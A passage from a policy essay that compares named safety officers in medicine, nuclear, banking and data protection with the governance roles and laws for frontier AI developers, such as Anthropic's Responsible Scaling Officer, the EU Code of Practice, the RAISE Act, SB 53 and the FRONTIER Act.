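| Qualified Person | Company notifies the regulator | No specific ban in the directive | Allowed, even for the owner |
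| Radiation Safety Officer | Hospital notifies the regulator within 30 days | General ban on retaliation against nuclear workers | Allowed, even for a physician the officer oversees |
| Responsible Official | Successor needs federal approval | No specific ban in the select agent rules | No similar post at another entity; other duties discouraged |
| Head of risk at an EU bank | Board must agree to a removal | Board approval, and pay independent of the business | Limited by a duty of independence |
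| EU data protection officer | Organisation sends the authority the new officer's details | Ban on dismissal or penalty for doing the job | Not allowed if they create a conflict of interests |

### The data protection officer

The data protection officer is the best protected officer in the table but has the least power. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, requires one at public authorities and at companies whose core activities involve monitoring people or using sensitive data on a large scale. The officer advises, monitors compliance and deals with the national data protection authority, but cannot veto or halt a project.

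Article 38(3) protects the officer's independence. The organisation must not instruct the officer on how to do the job, and must not dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The officer must also report directly to the highest level of management. An organisation that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban on dismissal has a gap, since an employer can claim another motive. *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, concerned a German company's head of legal affairs, who was also its data protection officer. She had been data protection officer for less than six months when Leistritz gave her notice in July 2018. The company said it was restructuring and would outsource both legal advice and data protection.

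Under the GDPR alone, the data protection officer would have had to show that her dismissal was connected to her work in that role. German law also protected her from dismissal for other reasons. If an employer is legally required to appoint a data protection officer, it can end that officer's employment only for a cause serious enough to justify dismissal without notice. This protection lasts for a year after the officer leaves the role. The lower German courts held that a restructuring was not such a cause.

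The Court of Justice had to decide whether Germany could give officers more protection against dismissal than the GDPR does. Some German lawyers thought it could not, partly because the German rule put economic pressure on companies to keep their officers for a long time. The court allowed the rule, reasoning that general protection against dismissal belongs to social policy, where member states may be stricter than the EU. But it held that national law must not keep officers in post if they have lost the professional qualities the job needs or are not doing it properly.

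The court also interpreted the GDPR's own protection broadly, so that it covers any decision that ends the officer's duties, puts them at a disadvantage or amounts to a penalty, and applies to contractors as well as employees. A contract Qualified Person has no such protection under the medicines directive. The German rule is still much stronger in practice than the GDPR's, because it requires the employer to show good cause, whereas a dispute under the GDPR is about the employer's motive.

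That protection can also make it hard to remove an officer who is the wrong person for the job. In the CJEU's *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the data protection officer also chaired the works council, the body that represents employees. The state data protection authority thought the two posts were incompatible and asked for his removal. X-FAB removed him in December 2017, but he sued and two German courts ruled in his favour.

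The Court of Justice ruled that a data protection officer may have other duties, but not ones that lead them to determine the objectives and methods of processing personal data. An officer with such duties would be checking their own decisions. National courts must apply this test case by case, looking at how the organisation works and its internal policies. Protection against dismissal must not keep an officer in post if a conflict of interests prevents them from acting independently.

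The case then returned to Germany's Federal Labour Court, which upheld the removal in June 2023, five and a half years after X-FAB had acted at the regulator's request. According to the court's press release, *Betriebsratsvorsitzender als Datenschutzbeauftragter?* (Bundesarbeitsgericht, 2023), a works council decides which personal data to demand from the employer and how to use them. Its chair represents the council in carrying out those decisions, so typically cannot also be a reliable data protection officer. The court left open whether an ordinary council member could.

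The strict German protection may not last. In March 2024, parliamentary committees recommended repealing section 38 of the Federal Data Protection Act, according to DataGuidance's *Germany* (2024). This section requires many private companies to appoint an officer and extends the strict dismissal rule to those companies. A full repeal would leave private-sector officers with the GDPR's weaker rule unless lawmakers moved the protection elsewhere. Inside Privacy's *German government proposes GDPR reform to shift responsibility to manufacturers* reports that the conference of German data protection authorities opposes abolishing company officers.

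### How independent the officers are in practice

The EDPB (2024), the board of Europe's data protection authorities, reported on a survey of organisations and their data protection officers. Depending on the country, between zero and 4.35 percent of respondents said the officer had been dismissed or penalised for doing the job. Milder interference was more common. In the median country, 13.82 percent said the officer received instructions on how to do the job, which the GDPR forbids, and in eight countries more than 20 percent did.

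Other answers suggest that employers can get around the protection. In the median country, only 47 percent of officers with a budget managed it themselves, and one authority thought the others might avoid criticising their organisation for fear of budget cuts. In four countries, at least 30 percent of respondents said the organisation did not expect the officer to report to top management at all. In seven countries, more than a fifth said the officer belonged to top management, so the officer may help make the decisions they are supposed to check.

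These figures probably understate the problem, because most respondents were the organisations themselves. About 55 percent of organisations chose the most favourable answer on whether the officer had enough information, compared with about 40 percent of officers. Most officers did think they had the means to do their job, according to the EDPB's press release on the survey, *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers*.

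I don't think the low dismissal figures prove that the ban works, partly because a company has little reason to dismiss someone whose advice it can ignore. It has a much stronger reason to dismiss a Qualified Person who refuses to release a profitable batch.

### Penalties for the officers themselves

The GDPR protects data protection officers from their employers without making them personally liable for the organisation's breaches. Qualified Persons, Radiation Safety Officers and Responsible Officials have less of this protection but can face personal legal penalties.

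The medicines directive leaves the punishment of Qualified Persons to each member state. Under Article 52, a country can use administrative measures or a professional code of conduct. It can also let the authorities suspend a Qualified Person as soon as proceedings begin. In France, where a pharmacist holds the role, the profession's disciplinary chambers can ban that person from practising. The directive does not require countries to publish their suspensions, so the EU-wide rate of suspension is hard to establish.

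The NRC is unlikely to penalise a Radiation Safety Officer for an honest mistake. Under 10 CFR 30.10, however, it can act against an employee who knowingly causes a violation or gives the NRC information they know to be false or incomplete. It does not normally fine individuals, but it can issue a notice of violation or bar the person from licensed work, and prosecutors can bring charges for wilful violations. The NRC publishes its actions against individuals, but these records cover Radiation Safety Officers together with reactor operators, radiographers and other workers, and many hospitals answer to state regulators instead.

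The law allows larger fines for Responsible Officials. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 set a maximum civil penalty of $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an entity, and both limits have since risen with inflation. In the best-known cases, however, the penalties fell on someone other than the Responsible Official. Texas A&M agreed in 2008 to pay $1 million over the failures described earlier. Thomas Butler, a plague researcher who ran a laboratory at Texas Tech University, received a two-year prison sentence in 2004, though most of his convictions concerned research contracts.

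This evidence does not show how often officers in any of the three roles are penalized. The known cases suggest that an officer is most likely to be penalized after lying or knowingly breaking a rule, and much less likely after reluctantly accepting a colleague's assurance. If so, the penalties do little to help an officer resist ordinary commercial pressure, which rarely involves being asked to lie.

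### Thomas Haider and MoneyGram

A regulator punished Thomas Haider for not using his powers as chief compliance officer (2003 to 2008) of MoneyGram, a US money transfer company. Fraudsters persuaded victims, many of them elderly, to send money through MoneyGram outlets, for example by posing as relatives in trouble. Some outlets took part in the fraud. MoneyGram's fraud department collected the complaints and could see which outlets attracted the most.

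In December 2014 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the part of the US Treasury that enforces money-laundering rules, imposed a $1 million penalty on Haider. Prosecutors sued to collect it and to bar him from the industry. They said he had failed to close outlets he had good reason to think were complicit, and had no proper policy for closing them. He had also organised the compliance programme so that analysts who reported suspicious transactions to the government generally did not see the fraud department's data.

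Haider argued that the law allowed such penalties only against the company. In January 2016 a federal judge in Minnesota disagreed and let the case continue. Haider settled in May 2017. He accepted responsibility for those three failures, paid $250,000 and agreed not to work in compliance for a money transmitter for three years.

Haider had something close to stop authority over the outlets, but using it would have meant an immediate conflict with sales. In its 2012 settlement with prosecutors, under which it forfeited $100 million, MoneyGram acknowledged that sales executives had resisted closing outlets that the fraud department wanted to shut. Haider's penalty came six years after he left, and his own settlement more than two years after that. A compliance officer who could have foreseen this outcome in 2007 might still have put off the conflict.

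### Executives who must sign the accounts

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 offers more systematic evidence about personal signatures. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress required the chief executive and chief financial officer of each listed company to certify its financial reports. Under section 906, an executive who knowingly signs a false certificate faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the executive does so wilfully, the maximum penalties rise to 20 years and $5 million.

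In June 2002, shortly before the Act passed, the US securities regulator ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate, most of them by 14 August. In *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?* (2007), Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem compared the shares of companies that certified on time with those of companies that did not, and found no significant market reaction for either group. Investors may already have known which accounts to distrust, or may not have thought that a signature added much.

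Beverly Hirtle's *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (2006) reached a different result for banks, whose loans are hard for outsiders to value. Shares in the 42 banking groups it studied generally rose when their CEOs certified the financial statements. This suggests that a signature is more informative when people cannot check the underlying facts themselves. The sample is small, though, and share prices measure what investors believe rather than whether the accounts are true.

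In *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?* (2006), Gerald Lobo and Jian Zhou compared the same companies' accounts before and after the certification rules. Afterwards, the companies made more cautious estimates where managers had discretion, and they recognised losses more quickly.

Companies seem to have replaced some of the manipulation with another kind. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), by Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys, found that companies' use of accounting estimates to improve their reported profits rose until 2002 and then fell. But companies increasingly used business decisions for the same purpose, such as cutting research spending or overproducing goods to lower the recorded cost of each one. Executives can truthfully certify accounts that reflect such decisions,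 even foolish ones.

None of these before-and-after comparisons isolates the effect of the signature. The same Act created a new regulator for auditors and required companies to assess their internal controls, and executives had just seen Enron's managers face prosecution. The evidence supports only the claim that signing under threat of prison, together with these other changes, made managers more careful about what the signature covered.

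Certification also does not remove pressure from superiors. *Why do CFOs become involved in material accounting manipulations?* (Mei Feng, Weili Ge and colleagues, 2011) compared companies that the US regulator had caught manipulating their accounts with similar companies that it had not. The finance chiefs had much the same financial incentives in both groups, but the chief executives of the manipulating companies had stronger incentives and more power. The researchers concluded that finance chiefs mostly gave in to pressure rather than seeking personal gain. Most of the cases date from before 2002, but HealthSouth, a hospital company, suggests that the problem continued after the reform. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to fraud, while a jury in 2005 acquitted its chief executive, Richard Scrushy, the first to stand trial for false certification under the Act.

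### When a self-interested officer would refuse

A simple model shows how protection and penalties work together. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and assumes an officer who cares about nothing except their own interest. Let p be the chance that a batch has a serious defect, q the chance that investigators trace the defect to the officer's decision, S the penalty, and R the personal cost of refusing, such as a lost bonus. The officer refuses when:

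p × q × S > R

If q is 0.5, S is £500,000 and R is £20,000, the officer refuses only when the chance of a serious defect exceeds 8 percent. The table shows what happens when the other numbers change.

| Chance of tracing (q) | Penalty (S) | Cost of refusing (R) | Refuses when p exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | £500,000 | £20,000 | 40% |
| 0.5 | £500,000 | £20,000 | 8% |
| 0.5 | £500,000 | £2,000 | 0.8% |
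| 0.5 | £5 million | £20,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | £5 million | £2,000 | 0.08% |

Reducing an officer's loss from refusing by 90% has the same effect on the decision as increasing the penalty tenfold. Lawmakers may find the reduction easier to achieve, since protection from dismissal does not require anyone to win a case against the officer. The first row shows that a severe penalty does little if nobody can tell who made the decision, which is why the Qualified Person's register matters.

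Officers can refuse too often as well as too rarely. Suppose a defective batch would do £5 million of harm and destroying a batch costs £100,000. Refusing then benefits society when the probability that the batch is defective exceeds 2 percent. An officer who refuses only above 8 percent will release some batches they should stop, and one who refuses at anything above 0.8 percent will stop some they should release.

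In the last row, the officer is far too cautious. If a factory makes 200 batches a year, each with a 0.1 percent chance of a serious defect, that officer refuses all of them. The company destroys £20 million of medicine to avoid an expected £1 million of harm.

For catastrophes the problem is the reverse, because nobody could pay a large enough penalty. If a decision could cause £1 trillion of harm and refusing it costs £100 million, refusal is worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeds one in 10,000. With q at 0.5 and R at £20,000, the penalty would have to be £400 million to make a self-interested officer refuse at that point, or £40 million with R at £2,000. Prison adds some deterrence, but sentences are limited too, and a big enough disaster might leave no working court to impose one.

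Real officers also care about patients, colleagues and their own reputations, which makes them safer than the officer in the model. But they are less safe if they fear an angry boss tomorrow and hardly think about a court case eight years away.

### Blame, paperwork and recruitment

One objection to personal penalties is that an employer may be happy to have an officer who can take the blame. Haider's case lends this some support, because he had to pay a penalty while the sales executives who resisted closing outlets faced no comparable one from the regulator. The risk is greatest when an officer's duties exceed their powers. A Responsible Official who could not get the money for a repair should not be penalized when the equipment fails.

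Regulators can reduce the risk by limiting the grounds for punishing officers. In a 2015 speech Andrew Ceresney, then head of enforcement at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said the agency generally brought cases against compliance officers who had taken part in misconduct, misled regulators or wholly failed to do their jobs. The last ground leaves room for judging officers in hindsight. Rules could also require anyone who overrules an officer to do so in writing and to take on the liability for that decision. The Duty of Responsibility already takes a similar approach by putting the risk on executives with real power.

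Another complaint is that frightened officers produce paperwork instead of safety. After Sarbanes-Oxley, many chief executives asked the managers below them to sign certificates of their own. The extra certificate is useful if a divisional manager admits a problem before signing, but it mainly spreads the blame if everyone signs because everyone else has.

Officers often have too little in writing. In the EDPB survey, only 36 percent of respondents said the organisation always recorded its reasons for not following the data protection officer's advice. Without that record, an officer whose advice the organisation ignored may later appear to have given none. A short note made at the time would usually be enough.

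Good candidates may also turn down a job that could ruin them. In the model, an officer who certifies 200 batches a year, each with a 0.01 percent chance of a serious defect, faces an expected penalty of £5,000 a year when S is £500,000. A higher salary could cover that. With a £5 million penalty, the expected penalty rises to £50,000 a year, and a careful person might refuse the job at any salary because a single penalty would ruin them. UK banks have complained that personal accountability puts off American candidates. But rural hospitals struggle to recruit Radiation Safety Officers even though the NRC rarely punishes honest mistakes, so fear of penalties cannot be the only cause of shortages.

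Employers could reassure candidates by promising to pay any fine, but then the officer would no longer risk a financial penalty for giving in to the employer. The FCA bars the firms it regulates from paying the fines it imposes on their staff. Paying for an officer's lawyer is more defensible, because an innocent officer also needs one.

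## Named safety roles in AI companies and AI law

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves some of its decisions about building and releasing them. Anthropic created the post itself and could abolish it with its board's approval, so the holder, unlike a Qualified Person, is not a legally designated officer. The main AI laws in the EU and the United States require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but mostly let them decide who is responsible.

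### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the company's published plan for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, gives the Responsible Scaling Officer six duties:

- proposing changes to the policy when needed
- approving "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy a model, based on the company's risk assessments
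- reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether it provides enough resources
- receiving and dealing with reports that the company may have broken the policy
- making judgment calls on how to interpret and apply the policy

Anthropic first promised to appoint such an officer in September 2023, in the original version of the policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The post survived what Anthropic (2026) calls a "comprehensive rewrite" of the policy in February 2026. The rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists the same six duties. Before the rewrite, the officer had a seventh duty, which was to notify the board promptly of any breach that posed a material risk of catastrophic harm. The company as a whole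 now promises to do this.

The standard the officer applies changed more than the post did. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. It now commits to delay only in certain situations, for example when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It says it remains free to pause in other cases. An officer who could have pointed to a missing safeguard under the old rule would now more often have to win an argument about overall risk, which is harder against a colleague who wants to launch.

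The duty to approve deployments resembles release authority, but the officer shares the most important decision with the chief executive. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and the two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them and no rule that a model stays blocked until the officer signs. The word "relevant" also leaves unclear which decisions need approval.

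Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model, whereas a Qualified Person makes a register entry for every batch. If Anthropic finds that a model it already uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. This applies to the risks of a model acting against its developer's intentions or automating AI research. The officer may have approved the model's internal use beforehand, but outsiders would see the reasoning only afterwards.

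The officer also helps to set the standard by proposing changes to the policy with the chief executive. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic publishes each revised policy with a record of the changes. A Qualified Person's company, by contrast, cannot loosen a test limit without the regulator's agreement.

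Anthropic has added several checks on the two executives. They must share their decision, the Risk Report and the internal feedback on it with the board and the Trust, so a serious objection from staff should reach people above them. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted final report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the danger anyway, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and a complaint about the officer must go to at least one board member.

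None of this makes the officer independent. Anthropic announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, would take over the post from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer. A co-founder is probably hard to bully and understands the models well. But a chief science officer who approves models is judging work he helps direct, like the physician who also serves as a hospital's Radiation Safety Officer. Anthropic bars its outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, but the policy's governance section does not set such a rule for the officer, protect the officer from dismissal or specify who may appoint a successor.

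California can fine large developers for breaking their own published safety frameworks. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with that law and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Anthropic might therefore be able to abolish the officer required by that policy without breaking any law, though doing so would embarrass the company.

### How other developers compare

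The most detailed comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an assessment by the non-profit SaferAI. It scores the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each company on each criterion, it gives a percentage score, quotes the framework and explains the reasoning.

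One criterion was whether the company had a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75 percent. Microsoft, the Canadian company Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25 percent for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. The other eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, scored zero. Stelling and colleagues treated this as part of a wider lack of independent oversight, since seven of the 12 companies also scored zero for involving internal auditors. They found it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

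These scores came out in December 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite, and measure what companies had written rather than what they did. Anthropic's 75 percent shows that it described a post in some detail, not that the person holding it has ever refused a launch. A company with a zero might have a forceful safety executive whom its framework doesn't mention, but regulators and the public would struggle to hold that executive to unpublished duties.

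The scores also suggest that better governance is achievable. The median company scored 20 percent on risk governance, while a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 75 percent. This was the widest gap among the four areas that Stelling and colleagues assessed. They suggest one possible reason is that AI companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas parts of AI risk analysis may need methods that researchers are still developing.

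Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a committee of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence about a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee decides whether to launch and can accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse that decision. OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness in December 2025, but the framework reserves the final decision for the company's leadership.

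Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework named three councils that might review and approve the company's response when a model approached a dangerous level of capability. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, leads one of them, the AGI Safety Council. Meta's framework, published the same month, lets a leadership team approve a model, require more safeguards or request further tests, but it does not name the team's members.

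The people on these committees may well be as cautious as Anthropic's officer, and a group can have more expertise than one person and may be harder to pressure. But after a disaster, each member could say that the others had agreed, which was the excuse the UK's banking commission complained about. OpenAI's arrangement assigns responsibility more clearly than the other two because the chief executive has to make the decision. However, it gives the safety specialists no release authority, and the chief executive also has to raise money and sell products.

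### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to things like public health and safety. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that companies can sign to demonstrate compliance. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, while Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply.

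Commitment 8 of the code's chapter on safety and security concerns who is responsible for what. A developer meets the main measure if it assigns four responsibilities in roughly this way:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who should have it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee, or an independent body such as a council |
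| Ownership | Managing the risks themselves | Executives who run the activities that create them, such as research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | Supporting and monitoring that work, including carrying out risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run those activities |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the company's processes are adequate | A suitable party such as the head of internal audit |

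The third row is the closest the main AI rules come to an independent AI risk officer. A company following the code could not assign this monitoring to the executive who runs research. Developers must also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible. The code encourages a culture in which staff can challenge decisions and the company does not retaliate against those who report concerns to the authorities.

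The code assigns responsibility. The chief risk officer in the third row monitors the work, but the code gives that officer no power to block a model or halt its training. The company chooses the executives, and the Commission doesn't vet them the way UK regulators vet bankers.

The code does not make any individual liable. If a developer breaks the AI Act, the Commission can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which gives a form of stop authority to the regulator rather than to anyone inside the company.

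Article 54 of the EU AI Act creates something like a Responsible Official. A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before putting a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years, and deals with the Commission's AI Office. A representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. Neither the medicines directive nor the US radiation rules require a departing officer to give the regulator such an explanation.

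A weakness of the rule is that the representative can be a company as well as a person. A developer could appoint its own Irish subsidiary, which would be unlikely to resign in protest. Even an independent law firm would know only what the developer chose to send it, whereas a laboratory's Responsible Official has to be on site.

### New York drops its senior personnel, California protects whistleblowers

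New York came close to requiring AI companies to name the people responsible for compliance. The 2025 text of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, required large developers to have a written safety and security protocol that would, among other things, "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". The text did not specify how senior these people should be or what powers they needed, and the state did not have to approve them. A developer could have complied by naming a vice-president. Even so, the state would have known whom to question, which it does not under a rule that only requires good governance.

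Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had agreed with the legislature to amend it, and on 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which take effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the old article and replaces it with a new one.

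The amended RAISE Act appears to have dropped the duty to designate senior personnel. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists ten subjects that a developer's safety framework must now cover. The closest to the old duty is "internal governance practices" to ensure that the company carries out the framework. A developer could meet that requirement with a named officer, a committee or a set of written procedures.

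The amended act requires large developers to give the state three points of contact in a disclosure statement, which the developers must renew every two years. These people need not have any authority over safety. The developer itself must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Every three months, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. At a select agent laboratory, the Responsible Official would do that reporting.

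A new office in the New York Department of Financial Services will enforce the RAISE Act. The department's cybersecurity rules already require most banks and insurers to have a chief information security officer. Each year that officer and the chief executive must sign either a certificate that the firm materially complied or an acknowledgement that it did not. The new office can make rules to implement the RAISE Act, including rules that require more reporting and publication. It might be able to ask developers who is responsible for their frameworks, but requiring them to appoint somebody with a veto would probably need a new law.

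New York modeled its amendments on California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Morrison Foerster, the two laws require identical safety frameworks, so SB 53 also lets developers choose their own internal governance. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, compared with $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear when a developer has broken its own framework.

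SB 53 bans developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects these employees when they tell a manager, the state's attorney general or a federal authority that they reasonably believe the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Once an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

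Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and the people who run OpenAI's safety tests would almost certainly qualify for this protection. SB 53 would protect them from punishment for speaking up, but a chief executive could still lawfully overrule them. The GDPR similarly protects data protection officers but lets companies ignore their advice.

The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection of its own. New York workers still have the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That may be enough for an employee who thinks a model could help someone build a weapon, but it less clearly helps one who thinks the company's tests were too weak to show whether the model could.

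### Federal proposals and the White House accord

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would legally require each large developer to identify "a primarily responsible corporate officer" for its safety framework. Before deploying a model, the company would also have to confirm that it had put the framework into effect. This confirmation would be a little like a Qualified Person's certificate if the officer had to sign it, but the proposal assigns it to the company. The proposal gives the officer no powers and sets no personal penalty for failing in the role.

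The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte dated 22 July 2026, is a much more detailed proposal. It would require a large developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it was following its own framework. The bill would not directly require a safety officer, but the auditor's report would have to assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out that framework.

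This indirect approach could work better than New York's original wording in one respect. An auditor could report that a safety chief had a title but no budget, and the developer would have to publish the report within 30 days, with redactions for trade secrets and security. But the bill would not define how much power a safety chief needs. An auditor who found that nobody could delay a launch might record it as a weakness or accept it because the company had not promised in its framework that anyone could.

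The bill does require personal signatures from outsiders. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". At least every six months, its lead partner would sign a report on whether the developer was keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low. The partner would certify that the report is accurate and complete, and that the organisation is qualified and free from conflicts of interest. The partner would not certify particular models for release, and the developer could lawfully launch one while the report was still under way.

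These verifiers would have to refer any present or impending catastrophic risk they found to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. But the verifying organisation would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, so losing its licence might be a more realistic threat than being sued. A verifier would have much less personal incentive than a Qualified Person to refuse to sign, but would also have less to fear from the developer's managers.

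The bill would authorize the Secretary of Commerce to suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Anyone who wilfully defied an order, or directed somebody else to, could face up to ten years in prison. The bill sets no comparable penalty for an executive who carelessly approved the model in the first place.

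An employee who disagreed with that approval would get little help from the bill. It would let members of the public report critical safety incidents confidentially, and an employee could perhaps use that channel, but it does not ban retaliation. Senator Chuck Grassley proposed such a ban separately in May 2025, in his AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. A state law requiring an in-house AI risk officer does not clearly fall into any of these areas, so states might still be able to pass one. The Act would be much more likely to block a requirement that the officer send reports to the state, or a law that let developers use an independent contractor to certify their models.

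On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) lists its main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these is a named officer, and the accord is not legally enforceable. A board committee could still help a safety executive who needed to complain to someone above the chief executive.

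This is how the AI instruments compare on the four powers:

| Instrument | Person or body named | Power granted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Responsible Scaling Officer | Something close to release authority, shared with the chief executive; responsibility for the policy |
| EU Code of Practice | Executives chosen by the company | Assigned responsibility |
| EU AI Act, Article 54 | Authorised representative, who may be a company | Acting for the provider before the regulator |
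| RAISE Act, 2025 text | Senior personnel | Assigned responsibility |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Three points of contact | None |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | None, though it protects safety staff from retaliation |
| Anthropic's proposed transparency framework | One corporate officer | Assigned responsibility |
| FRONTIER Act | Three points of contact; auditors assess senior personnel | None inside the company; stop authority for the Secretary of Commerce |
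| White House accord | A board committee | None |

### Why UK finance has no separate senior manager for AI

In an October 2022 discussion paper, the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA considered adding AI to the responsibilities that UK financial firms must assign to a named senior manager. They summarised the replies a year later in a feedback statement, *FS2/23*. Most respondents thought a new responsibility would not improve governance, mainly because firms use AI in many parts of the business, where existing senior managers already answer for the results. If a bank's lending model discriminates against some customers, the executive in charge of lending should not be able to blame a head of AI.

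The feedback statement proposed no new policy, so the regulators kept the existing system without permanently ruling out the idea. Many of the respondents were firms that would have had to carry out the new duty. Their argument is still reasonable for a bank, where the person who runs lending can decide not to use a model at all, but it is weaker for a company whose main business is developing the models.

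In an April 2024 update on AI, the FCA explained that under its existing rules, technology systems usually come under the chief operations function, and the chief risk officer is responsible for overall risk controls, which can include those for AI. The PRA had already gone a little further for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Under its principles on model risk, in effect since May 2024, these banks should make a senior manager responsible for managing the risks of all their models, including AI models and much simpler ones, such as a formula that predicts how many borrowers will default.

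The House of Commons Treasury Committee thought firms needed more help, and in January 2026 it recommended that the FCA publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers should have about the AI systems in their area. The committee wanted the regulator to clarify the existing responsibility rather than create a new post.

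## Applying the four models to a frontier AI developer

How much an AI risk officer could do at a frontier developer would depend on the officer's legal powers and on when a problem appeared. A developer trains a model, uses it internally, lets outsiders test it, releases it and then keeps changing it, and the model can cause harm at any of these stages.

### From training to later updates

| Stage | Release authority | Stop authority | Acting for the developer | Assigned responsibility |
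| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | No effect, since nothing leaves the company | Halt the run | Report an escape or a theft of the model | Answer for monitoring and containment |
| Internal deployment | Works only if the law treats internal use as a release | Withdraw staff access | Report dangerous behaviour inside the company | Answer for what the model can reach |
| Outside testing | Approve limited access for testers | End a test | Pass testers' findings to the regulator | Answer for acting on the findings |
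| Public release | Block the model until certified | Withdraw it from customers | Submit the safety assessment and answer questions | Answer for the decision to launch |
| Later updates | Block any update that counts as a new model | Restore the previous version | Report incidents and major changes | Answer for faults that updates introduce |

A developer can halt a training run without losing the whole run. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that runs routinely fail partway and that developers restart them from a saved copy. A one-day halt would therefore delay the run by a day and leave some computers idle, whereas a factory that rejects a batch loses the batch. Knowing when to halt is harder. If models develop dangerous properties, Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to happen during training, when those properties are hardest to measure.

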